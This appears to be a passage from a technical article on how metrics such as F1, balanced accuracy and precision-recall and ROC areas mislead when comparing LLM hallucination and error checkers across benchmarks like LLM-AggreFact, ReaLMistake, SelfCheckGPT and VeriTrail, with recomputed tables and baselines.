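| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 69.0% | 81.7% | 90.2% | 81.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from model responses | 76.0% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 76.6% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 90.6% |

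GauntletScore has similar balanced accuracy on RAGTruth (87.8%) and REVEAL, but its F1 is 49.0% on RAGTruth and 91.4% on REVEAL. Only about a third of its flags on RAGTruth are correct, because it wrongly flags 15% of a very large number of supported claims. Its balanced accuracy on RAGTruth is therefore of little use to someone who has to review those flags.

The choice of metric also changes the winner on four of the eleven datasets. Hobbs and Hinson tested one of the component models, which they call Reader A, on the same claims. Reader A flags fewer claims than GauntletScore on all four:

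| Dataset | Checker | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (7.8% unsupported) | GauntletScore | 87.8% | 49.0% |
| RAGTruth (7.8% unsupported) | Reader A | 85.8% | 59.4% |
| AggreFact-XSum (48.9% unsupported) | GauntletScore | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| AggreFact-XSum (48.9% unsupported) | Reader A | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| WiCE (69.0% unsupported) | GauntletScore | 81.9% | 90.2% |
| WiCE (69.0% unsupported) | Reader A | 85.8% | 88.4% |
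| FactCheck-GPT (76.0% unsupported) | GauntletScore | 80.9% | 90.0% |
| FactCheck-GPT (76.0% unsupported) | Reader A | 81.3% | 88.0% |

GauntletScore wins on RAGTruth by balanced accuracy but loses by F1. As the algebra predicts, the reverse is true on the other three datasets, where unsupported claims are much more common.

### Averaging over datasets

A checker's score on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracies on the benchmark's eleven datasets. SummaC averages scores the same way. Pooling all the claims and calculating balanced accuracy once can give a very different number, as Do Rosario and Atef (2026) found in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* when they compared two verifiers on a sample of LLM-AggreFact.

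Pooling has a serious flaw when prevalence varies this much, because it can reward a program that only recognizes which dataset a claim comes from. Such a program could flag everything in WiCE, FactCheck-GPT and REVEAL, where most claims are unsupported, and pass everything else. On the pooled claims, it would have a recall of 42.3% and a specificity of 96.1%, for a balanced accuracy of 69.2%. But its balanced accuracy on each dataset would be 50%, so its unweighted average would also be 50%.

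Because the average is unweighted, a few claims can have a lot of influence on it. RAGTruth has 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims and WiCE has 358, but each dataset determines one-eleventh of the average. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, and each of them affects the average as much as 265 supported claims from RAGTruth.

GauntletScore leads Reader A by 1.66 points on the full benchmark. About half of that lead comes from AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore detected 33 of the 57 unsupported claims and Reader A detected 21. Hobbs and Hinson give a 95% confidence interval of 69.8% to 83.0% for GauntletScore's balanced accuracy on this dataset. They report an overall lead of 0.90 points when AggreFact-CNN is excluded.

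### The leaderboard from 2024 to 2026

In the original 2024 results, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% and MiniCheck-FT5, which was more than 400 times cheaper to run, averaged 74.7%. Those averages cover ten datasets, so they aren't strictly comparable with later scores. In January 2025, Godbole and Jia reported averages of 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later model in the MiniCheck series, and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. All of these checkers now score well below the leaders.

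According to Hobbs and Hinson, models that return a choice and a probability instead of writing text held the top five places by 15 November 2026. Nimble-v4-max led with 79.5%, followed by Clef (79.0%), Decider v1.2 and Jev 1.13.0 (both 78.7%), and d1-ultra (78.5%). GauntletScore averaged 79.51% in its makers' own test, compared with 79.45% for nimble-v4-max before rounding. Without AggreFact-CNN, nimble-v4-max would be ahead of GauntletScore by about 0.8 points.

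These differences are too small to show which checker is best. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval, 78.47% to 80.53%, is wider than the gap between first and fifth place. The test labels are also public, and Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that any model on the leaderboard may have seen them in training.

Progress has been uneven across the datasets. On WiCE, GPT-4 scored 80.4% in 2024 and nimble-v4-max scores 87.1%. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2%, and the six systems with the highest averages in November 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Poor labels could explain this plateau. Godbole and Jia warn that some of the benchmark's human labels may be wrong or ambiguous, and that annotators sometimes had information that the checkers don't get.

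## ReaLMistake: when most responses contain errors

Unsupported claims are the majority in three of LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets. In ReaLMistake, a 2024 benchmark of errors by language models, most responses in every part contain errors. The ReaLMistake paper compares checkers by F1 and reports that many did worse than random guessing. The number that did worse depends on how the random guesses are made, and on one task, ranking the checkers by balanced accuracy instead of F1 nearly reverses their order.

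### A benchmark designed to contain errors

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, wanted errors that models make naturally and that people can judge objectively. They collected 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on three tasks:

- **Math problems:** write a word problem and its solution, following a list of requirements.
- **Fact verification:** check every piece of information in a Wikipedia sentence against excerpts from web pages.
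- **Answerability:** answer a factual question, or call it unanswerable if it contains a mistake or needs knowledge from after a given date.

ReaLMistake's error rates are deliberately high because easy tasks would have produced too few errors to study. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the responses, and a second annotator verified each label. The positive class includes any error, such as failing to follow an instruction, so it is broader than "unsupported by the source".

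Kamoi and colleagues then used twelve models as checkers, with four prompts each, and reported the averages. The table compares the best F1 on each part with the F1 of three baselines that ignore the response. The baseline scores are calculated from the error rates.

| Responses | Error rate | Flag half at random: F1 | Flag at the error rate: F1 | Always flag: F1 | Best checker: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
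| GPT-4, math problems | 62.1% | 55.4% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4, fact verification | 62.9% | 55.7% | 62.9% | 77.2% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4, answerability | 62.1% | 55.4% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.8% |
| Llama 2, math problems | 80.0% | 61.5% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2, fact verification | 80.6% | 61.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| Llama 2, answerability | 81.2% | 61.9% | 81.2% | 89.7% | 77.4% |

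Human experts, tested on 35 responses from each part, scored between 90.0% and 100%, so the labels leave plenty of room above every baseline.

### Random flagging or constant flagging

The paper's random baseline flags each response with probability equal to the error rate, π, so its precision, recall and F1 all equal π. Only 11 of the 72 checker results (twelve models on six parts of the benchmark) beat it. Just one result, from GPT-4-0125 (the January 2024 version of GPT-4) on Llama 2's math problems, beats the harder baseline of flagging every response. About a third of the results beat a coin flip.

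Most readers will take "random baseline" to mean the best score a checker can get without reading the responses. For F1, van de Bijl and colleagues showed that always flagging gets that score. A baseline that flags at the error rate gets a lower F1, though it produces a realistic number of flags and gives precision, recall and F1 the same reference value. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports the scores of a coin flip and both constant answers beside those of its checkers. This takes almost no work and saves readers from having to work out which baseline matters.

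All of these baselines have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The paper doesn't report balanced accuracy, but readers can calculate it from the paper's other numbers.

### Recovering balanced accuracy from precision and recall

Suppose a paper gives a checker's precision p, its recall t and the prevalence π. True positives make up πt of all items. For every p correct flags there are 1 − p wrong ones, so false positives make up πt(1 − p)/p of all items. Dividing by the share of correct responses, 1 − π, gives the false positive rate:

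**f = t × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p**

Balanced accuracy is then (t + 1 − f)/2.

When detecting errors in GPT-4's responses on the fact verification task, Llama 2 70B has an F1 of 69.9% and GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, has an F1 of 12.7%. Of the 140 responses, 88 contain errors, so π/(1 − π) is 88/52, or 1.69. Llama 2 has a recall of 83.2% and a precision of 62.4%, so its false positive rate f is 0.832 × 1.69 × 0.603, or about 85%. It flags correct responses about as often as erroneous ones, and its balanced accuracy is about 49%. GPT-4-0613 has a recall of 6.8% and a precision of 100%, so its f is zero and its balanced accuracy is about 53%.

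The 57-point gap in F1 therefore comes almost entirely from how often the two models flag responses. Llama 2 flags about 84% of them and GPT-4-0613 about 4%. Random flagging at those rates would give F1 scores of about 72% and 8%.

Both models are close to chance on this task, and GPT-4-0613 is not clearly the better checker. It flags about six responses per prompt, all correctly, but six responses picked at random would all contain errors about 6% of the time.

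### Averages over prompts

The formula is exact for one set of verdicts, but the published figures are averages over four prompts. Precision is a ratio, so putting its average into the formula doesn't generally give the average false positive rate. The prompts also had a large effect on recall. Kamoi and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answer options changed it by an average of 16.0 points with one wording and 27.2 with the other.

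An invented case shows how large the error can be. Suppose a checker reviews GPT-4's 140 math problems with four prompts. With three of them it flags every response, and with the fourth it flags only one, correctly. Its average recall is 75.3%, its average precision 71.6% and its average F1 58.1%. The formula gives a balanced accuracy of 63%, but the true figure is about 50% for every prompt. Llama 2 70B's published averages on this task are 75.3%, 73.0% and 59.5%, which fit this pattern well but don't prove that the paper's prompts behaved this way.

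A quick test for this problem is to compare the harmonic mean of average precision and recall with the published F1. For Llama 2 on the math problems, the harmonic mean is 74.1%, far from the published F1 of 59.5%. On fact verification the two numbers are 71.3% and 69.9%, so the formula is safer to use there.

Specificity is better calculated from accuracy than from precision, because accuracy is a weighted sum of recall and specificity with the same weights for every prompt. The formula is (accuracy − πt)/(1 − π), and it also holds for averages. For Llama 2 on the math problems, this method gives a balanced accuracy of 53%, compared with 65% from precision. On fact verification, the two methods agree to within half a percentage point for both models in the worked example.

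The paper's appendix reports accuracy, which makes it possible to calculate the last two columns below for all twelve checkers on fact verification of GPT-4's responses:

| Checker | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 77.2% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.9% | 83.2% | 84.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.4% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 47.6% |
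| Gemma 7B | 60.3% | 60.5% | 65.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 57.7% | 60.8% | 65.3% | 47.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.9% | 45.2% | 63.1% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.9% | 38.6% | 20.2% | 59.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.8% | 44.3% | 41.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 45.8% | 39.2% | 36.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.4% | 36.9% | 32.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 24.9% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4-0125 | 20.8% | 11.9% | 1.4% | 55.2% |
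| GPT-4-0613 | 12.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 53.4% |

The five models with the highest F1 all have a balanced accuracy below 50%, and the other seven are all above it. Most of these values are too close to 50% to be informative individually, since the standard error is as high as four points with so few responses. Mistral's low value may also result from how invalid answers were counted. Kamoi and colleagues classed answers without a clear verdict as invalid, and counting those as wrong would lower the calculated specificity.

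### What the low F1 scores show

The paper's main conclusion, that strong models missed most errors, doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. On GPT-4's responses, Claude 3 Opus's recall ranged from 26.4% to 38.6%. GPT-4-0125 found 59.5% of the errors in math problems but only about 12% on the other two tasks. If GPT-4-0613 had screened the 140 fact verifications, it would have passed about 134, of which 61% contained errors, barely below the 63% before screening.

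Stronger models also tended to flag fewer responses as wrong. When models checked GPT-4's responses on the fact verification task, their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with precision and −0.77 with recall. Flagging fewer responses lowers F1 heavily when most responses are wrong.

A checker can be more useful than always flagging even when its F1 is lower. On Llama 2's answerability responses, GPT-4-0125 had an F1 of 75.9%, below both always flagging and the paper's random baseline. Its recall was 62.1% and its false positive rate about 5%, for a balanced accuracy of about 79%. About 37% of the responses it didn't flag were correct, compared with 19% of all responses. Always flagging can't help anyone find the correct responses, because it flags those too.

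On Llama 2's math problems, GPT-4-0613 had an F1 of 88.7%, just under the 88.9% from flagging every response, while GPT-4-0125 had 90.8%. GPT-4-0613 had the higher balanced accuracy, at about 87% against 84%. That difference is small given that this part has only 32 correct responses, but both versions are far above the 50% a constant answer would get.

A high error rate also makes it easy for a detector to be right for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 wrote a problem about a runner who covers 12.8 kilometers an hour for 2.5 hours, and correctly gave the distance as 32 kilometers. The experts marked the response as an error because the problem ignored some requirements. Llama 2 70B also flagged it, but its explanation was that the distance should be 3.2 kilometers. This counts as a true positive because the verdict matches the label. Kamoi and colleagues found that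 the open models' explanations were often wrong even when their verdicts were right.

### Newer models on similar test sets

The twelve checkers date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Newer tests on other data show that constant flagging can be a problem even for much stronger models.

Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, gave models 105 sets of company financial statements, 62 of which contained an error that Panda had inserted. Seven of the fourteen models with complete runs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set. Their F1 was 74.3%, exactly the score for always flagging. The balanced accuracies here follow from the published recall and false positive rates:

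| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% | 59.6% |
| Seven models that flagged everything | 100% | 100% | 74.3% | 50% |
| Program with fixed accounting rules | 51.6% | 0% | 68.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 60.8% | 64.5% |

Gemma 3 27B has the lowest F1 of the systems tested, but only Claude Sonnet 4 and the rule-based program have a higher balanced accuracy.

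The prompt probably caused many of the false flags. It listed simple accounting relationships to check, but the statements omitted some line items, so the visible numbers often didn't add up even when nothing was wrong. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with current assets of $35.0 billion, which included items not shown. Panda warns that the results apply to this one prompt. Some inserted numbers also had telltale decimals, which helped Claude Sonnet 4 get its perfect score. After Panda rounded them, the model's recall fell to 79.0%, still with no false flags.

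Smaller models show a similar pattern on medical notes. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open models on four sets of notes, many with inserted errors. In 178 of 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 but balanced accuracy was at most 0.6. Across models and datasets, the correlation between the share of notes flagged and F1 was 0.85.

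Unlike ReaLMistake, their test includes pairs of notes that differ by one sentence, with an error in only one of them. A checker gets credit for a pair only if it flags the erroneous note and passes the other, so a checker that always gives the same answer scores zero. On one English set, the three open models with the highest F1, all above 0.65, got both notes right in only 4.5% to 5.9% of pairs. GPT-5 mini had a similar F1 on that set, 0.66, but got 42.3% of pairs right and had a balanced accuracy of 0.69. Flagging every note would have given an F1 of about 0.685, higher than GPT-5 mini's.

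The strongest recent models still raise too many false flags on some tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check the work of AI agents. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, with a normalized balanced accuracy of 62.1. If chance is zero on that scale, as is usual, this corresponds to an ordinary balanced accuracy of about 81%. Across the 19 models, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On a test set with mostly invalid solutions, F1 would largely hide this weakness.

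How well models detect reasoning errors depends strongly on the task. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested whether reasoning models could find the first mistake in a chain of steps. One of them, QwQ-32B, was right 94.6% of the time when the steps tracked shuffled objects, but 53.2% of the time when they sorted words. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), every checker, including the much newer gpt-6-sol, had a balanced accuracy close to chance on a set of reasoning chains that didn't involve arithmetic.

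## SelfCheckGPT: precision-recall curves when most sentences are wrong

Kamoi and colleagues scored ReaLMistake's checkers by F1, which depends on the threshold and on prevalence. The area under a precision-recall curve covers every threshold but still depends on prevalence. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) reported in *SelfCheckGPT* that their best checker had an area of 93.4% for detecting wrong sentences. Since 73% of the sentences were wrong, random scores would give an area of about 73%.

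### Three ways to define the positive class

GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles, mostly about people. Annotators judged 761 of the 1,908 sentences to be entirely invented ("major inaccurate"), 631 to be partly wrong ("minor inaccurate") and 516 to be accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and when they disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the worse label.

SelfCheckGPT needs no source document. It asks the model for 20 more passages on the same subject and checks whether they agree with the first, on the theory that invented details will vary. In the best version, ChatGPT answers whether each new passage supports a given sentence, and the sentence's score is essentially the share of "no" answers.

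Manakul and colleagues calculated the area under the precision-recall curve for three positive classes. The first contains all inaccurate sentences. The second contains only the major inaccuracies, and its test set leaves out passages GPT-3 invented completely. The third contains the accurate sentences, so the checker must rank the least suspicious sentences first.

| Positive class | Sentences in the class | Area for random scores | Best checker's area | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
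|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 1,392 of 1,908 | 73.0% | 93.4% | 20.5 points | 76% |
| Major inaccurate | 485 of 1,632 | 29.7% | 53.2% | 23.5 points | 33% |
| Factual | 516 of 1,908 | 27.0% | 67.1% | 40.1 points | 55% |

With inaccurate sentences as the positive class, random guessing has an area under the precision-recall curve of about 73%, so a perfect checker would gain only 27 points and one with an area of 90% would gain 17. GPT-3's own word probabilities, averaged over each sentence, have an area of 83.2%, which is only 38% of the possible gain.

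The first and third rows describe the same checker, sentences and scores. The area under the precision-recall curve falls by 26 points when "factual" becomes the positive class, although the gain over the floor doubles. The area under the ROC curve would be the same in both rows, because swapping the classes and reversing the order of the scores doesn't change which pairs of sentences the checker ranks correctly.

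A high random baseline also makes improvements hard to see. Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 sampled passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The area for inaccurate sentences rose by only 0.2 points, to 93.6%, but it rose by 12.1 points for major inaccuracies and 6.0 for factual sentences, so the real text clearly helped.

### Why one floor moves and the other doesn't

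A program that gives every sentence a random score flags a random sample of sentences at any threshold. Its precision is therefore about π, so its precision-recall curve is a horizontal line at that height, and the area under it is π. Its recall equals its false positive rate, so its ROC curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 50% for any π.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the example of a test set with one positive for every ten negatives, where the precision-recall baseline is 9%.

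In small test sets, the expected average precision of a random ranking is somewhat higher than the prevalence π, because a positive ranked near the top by chance raises average precision substantially. With 5 unsupported items among 200, the expected value is 4.9%, almost twice the prevalence of 2.5%. With SelfCheckGPT's 1,908 sentences, the difference is only about 0.1 percentage points.

A checker that gives every item the same score can only flag nothing or flag everything. If it flags nothing, precision is 0/0, which is undefined. If it flags everything, recall is 100% and precision is π. The precision-recall plot therefore has a single point, and average precision is π. The ROC plot has two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the line between them is the same diagonal as for random scores.

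Software can miscalculate the area under the precision-recall curve for a constant score. If a program breaks ties by file order and the unsupported items come first, a constant score gets an area of 100%. Some programs also start the curve at 0% recall and 100% precision. Drawing a straight line from there to the constant score's only real point would give an area of 86.5% on SelfCheckGPT's sentences. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that points can be joined with straight lines on a ROC curve but not on a precision-recall curve, and that ROCR, a popular plotting package, couldn't do the correct calculation.

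SelfCheckGPT's weakest results came from testing whether other language models' word probabilities could reveal GPT-3's errors. Using the average probability in each sentence, OPT-30B had an area under the curve of 67.7% for inaccurate sentences. This was five points below the floor, though a reader who took 50% as chance would think the method had some skill. Its scores for whole passages had a correlation of −0.32 with human judgments of inaccuracy, which confirms that it tended to flag the more accurate passages. Seven of the nine models tested this way were below the floor.

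### Which curve suits imbalanced data?

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall curves because people misread ROC curves when positives are rare. A fairly low false positive rate looks good on an ROC curve even when most flags are wrong, as most of GauntletScore's were on RAGTruth.

Many later papers turned this into a general rule that precision-recall areas are better for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues reject that rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often stated it without a citation or cited papers that didn't argue for it.

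Their main argument starts from a formula for each area. Take each unsupported item in turn, set the threshold at its score, and note the false positive rate f and the flag rate q. Averaging over the unsupported items gives:

- ROC area = 1 − average of f
- precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f/q

For random scores, f equals q on average, so the second formula gives π, as expected. For any other checker on a fixed test set, the important difference is that the second formula divides by q. When the threshold is high, q is small, so false flags near the top of the list reduce the precision-recall area much more than those further down, whereas the ROC area weights all false flags equally.

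In a ranking of ten sentences, five of them unsupported, swapping a supported sentence in first place with an unsupported one in second adds 10 points to average precision. Correcting the same mistake in ninth and tenth place adds only 1.1 points. Either correction adds 4 points to the ROC area. McDermott and colleagues prove the general result for any two mistakes of this kind, whatever the prevalence.

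This probably explains a reversal in SelfCheckGPT's results. Manakul and colleagues scored each sentence from GPT-3's word probabilities, using either the average or the least likely word. The least likely word gave the larger precision-recall area for inaccurate sentences (87.5% against 83.2%), but the average gave the larger area for factual ones (54.0% against 50.5%). The first area depends mostly on the order of the most suspicious sentences and the second on the order of the least suspicious, so the least likely word seems to rank the most suspicious sentences better and the average the least suspicious. ROC areas would have put the two scores in the same order both times.

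McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter. The precision-recall area is suitable when false flags do serious harm and reviewers read only the top of the list. If missing an unsupported claim is worse than a false flag, it is a poor fit, even when unsupported claims are rare, because it gives the least weight to unsupported claims with low scores, which matter most in that case.

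They also show that selecting models by precision-recall area can favor groups with more positives. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the overall precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group. In one version, the 1% group's ROC area got worse. Results on real data were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences but showed the predicted bias when prevalences differed more. A developer who tunes a checker on all of RAGTruth might therefore improve it on business descriptions, where errors are common, and neglect news summaries. However, the proof covers only the extreme case in which one group has almost no positives.

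The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss evaluating a finished model on data that ideally has the same class balance as in real use. McDermott and colleagues mainly object to using the area under the precision-recall curve to compare models when nobody knows how they will be used. For a checker, precision is essential once the prevalence in deployment is known. The ROC area is safer for comparing results across test sets, because two precision-recall areas with different floors aren't on the same scale.

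### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull's precision-recall-gain curves (2015) try to keep the focus on precision while removing the moving floor. They rescale both axes in the way that F-gain rescales F1:

- precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)
- recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

F-gain is the arithmetic mean of precision gain and recall gain. Random scores have a precision of about π, the share of positives, so their precision gain is about zero at any prevalence, while a precision of 100% has a gain of 1. On SelfCheckGPT's sentences, a precision of 90% is a gain of 0.70 when inaccurate sentences are the positive class, but a precision of only 60% is a gain of 0.75 when factual sentences are the positive class.

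The drawback is that the standard plot leaves out the region where recall is below π, because recall gain is negative there. Leaving it out makes sense for F1, because flagging every sentence would give a higher F1 than any threshold in that region. But at a prevalence of 73%, the plot omits every threshold with a recall below 73%. A reviewer with time to read only the 50 most suspicious sentences would be working entirely in the omitted region.

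Calculating the area under a gain curve also requires the whole original curve. The last column of the table above rescales only the published areas, which is a rougher correction.

### One threshold, or only labels

A deployed checker uses one threshold, while the area under a precision-recall curve covers thresholds that nobody would choose. Two checkers can have the same area even if one is much better at the threshold in use. The area also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but could stop a checker with a threshold of 0.5 from flagging anything. SummaC-Conv had this kind of problem with its fixed threshold on FactCheck-GPT.

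Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that ROC and precision-recall curves both need scores. A checker that returns only labels has one useful point on each plot. Joining its ROC point to the two corners with straight lines gives an area of (1 + t − f)/2, which equals balanced accuracy, where t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. Its average precision is t × precision + (1 − t) × π, where π is the proportion of positives.

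The second formula shows how much of SelfCheckGPT's fall from 93.4% to 67.1% could come from the class proportions alone. On the same sentences, a checker that labels 80% of each class correctly would have an average precision of 87.8% with "inaccurate" as the positive class and 53.2% with "factual". Its ROC area would be 80% either way.

### What OpenHalDet and HalluScan report

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), one of two large 2026 benchmarks that use ROC area as their main metric, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, including two versions of SelfCheckGPT. The version that uses a small model to look for contradictions had average ROC areas between 62.2% and 69.6%, depending on which model wrote the responses. In the original paper, the same version had a precision-recall area of 92.5% for inaccurate sentences. The gap is weak evidence about whether the method has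 become less effective, because the tasks differ, OpenHalDet uses 5 samples instead of 20, and random guessing would give a ROC area of 50% but a precision-recall area of 73%.

OpenHalDet's results tables have no row for a trivial baseline and don't give the share of hallucinated responses in each dataset. The missing baseline matters less for ROC areas, because readers can fill in the 50% themselves. But they can't work out the baseline's precision without knowing the share of hallucinated responses.

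The 50% floor is also slightly too low here. Li and colleagues use the test set to decide whether high or low scores should count as suspicious, and none of the areas in their tables is below 50%. If they always choose the more favorable direction, a useless method will score above 50% on average. For one model's answers to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the test set had only 33 responses, and the printed areas imply a split of 10 to 23. Random scores would then give an average area of about 59%.

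*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models. The error rate was 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Three of the models made no errors on ARC-Challenge, so the ROC area was undefined for 18 of the 72 combinations of method, model and question set. The highest area, 91.5%, came from one model's 50 answers to TruthfulQA. The four models gave only 14 correct answers to those questions in total, so this result must depend on very few correct answers.

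Cherif names three baselines (random scores, always flagging, and always choosing the majority class) but doesn't include them in the results tables. With thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA, the six methods averaged an F1 of 85% on TruthfulQA and 82% on Natural Questions, below the 96% and 85% that always flagging would have scored.

Even a ROC area can need a baseline above 50% if it pools tasks with different error rates. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's internal signals, in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. On Llama-2-7B's responses in RAGTruth, ReDeEP had a pooled ROC area of 73.2%, but its areas on the three individual tasks were 39.5%, 57.7% and 63.6%. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else had a pooled area of 71.2%.

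The same problem is worse in HalluScan. The best method, in which models rate their confidence in their own answers, had a pooled area of 68.8%. Given the published error rates, a program that used only the question set each answer came from would have a pooled area of about 91%. None of Cherif's three baselines would reveal this, because they ignore the question set too.

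## VeriTrail, FaithBench and a legal chatbot: checkers that give nearly the same answer every time

Seven models in Panda's test on financial statements flagged every item, which is easy to notice because recall and the false positive rate are both exactly 100%. A checker that gives the same answer for nearly every item is harder to spot, especially when a paper reports only precision, recall and F1. Three evaluations from 2024 and 2025 contain likely examples.

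### Opposite answers, equal F1

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a checker for text that a language model writes in several stages, such as a summary of summaries. The paper compares it with six other checkers on two sets of claims, one from summaries of 22 recent books and the other from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. A claim counts as unsupported unless the source strongly implies every part of it.

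They left out claims for which any checker had answered "inconclusive". The published percentages then match 96 unsupported and 609 supported claims from the books, and 127 unsupported and 390 supported claims from the news. Prevalence is therefore 13.6% for the books and 24.6% for the news. Because of this imbalance, Metropolitansky and Larson chose macro-F1 and balanced accuracy as their main metrics. The F1 scores and counts below, for the news claims, follow from their figures for each class:

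| Checker | Unsupported claims flagged (of 127) | Supported claims flagged (of 390) | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 127 | 390 | 39.4% | 50.0% | 19.7% |
| INFUSE | 127 | 389 | 39.5% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 37 | 24 | 39.4% | 61.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89 | 214 | 41.4% | 57.6% | 49.8% |
| AlignScore | 70 | 116 | 44.7% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
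| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 55 | 18 | 55.0% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages | 73 | 37 | 61.6% | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50.0% | 43.0% |

INFUSE flagged 516 of the 517 claims. This small model ranks a document's sentences by relevance to the claim, adds the most relevant ones to a set of evidence until more sentences stop helping, and then estimates the probability that the evidence implies the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson also gave GPT-4.1 Mini as many of the articles as would fit in its input, usually about 80%, and asked for a verdict. It passed 88% of the claims.

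The two checkers have almost the same F1, so a reader who saw only that score would have no reason to prefer either one. For INFUSE it is 2 × 127/(127 + 516), or 39.5%, and for GPT-4.1 Mini it is 2 × 37/(127 + 61), or 39.4%. INFUSE has perfect recall and a precision equal to the prevalence. GPT-4.1 Mini misses 71% of the unsupported claims, but 61% of its flags are correct.

Balanced accuracy puts GPT-4.1 Mini 11 points ahead of INFUSE, and macro-F1 puts it 43 points ahead. The macro-F1 gap exaggerates the difference in skill. INFUSE's macro-F1 is low because it passed only one supported claim, so its F1 on the supported class is 0.5%, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini. But a program that never flags anything gets 86.0% on that class. Of the 43 points, 23 are the difference in macro-F1 between never flagging and always flagging at this prevalence.

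INFUSE's threshold also explains part of its result. Metropolitansky and Larson tried five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, flagged every claim whose probability was below the threshold, and reported the one with the highest macro-F1, which was 0.5, the lowest of the five. Only one claim reached 0.5, even though they compared each claim with every article and kept the highest probability. On about a third of the news claims, INFUSE's ROC area was 0.58, close to the 0.61 for GPT-4.1 Mini, so its scores contained some information. A threshold well below 0.5 would probably have given a balanced accuracy above 50.1%. A threshold of zero, which flags nothing, would have more than doubled its macro-F1 without using that information.

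The same two checkers also have nearly equal F1 scores on the book claims, but there the other two metrics disagree:

| Checker, book claims | Unsupported flagged (of 96) | Supported flagged (of 609) | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE | 79 | 385 | 28.2% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 17 | 8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

INFUSE scores slightly higher than GPT-4.1 Mini on balanced accuracy but 20 points lower on macro-F1. Both checkers are somewhat useful here. About 7% of the claims INFUSE passed are unsupported, half the overall rate of 13.6%, but it passed only a third of all claims. Most of GPT-4.1 Mini's 25 flags are correct, but the 680 claims it passed are unsupported almost as often (11.6%) as claims overall.

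### Two settings of VeriTrail, two winners

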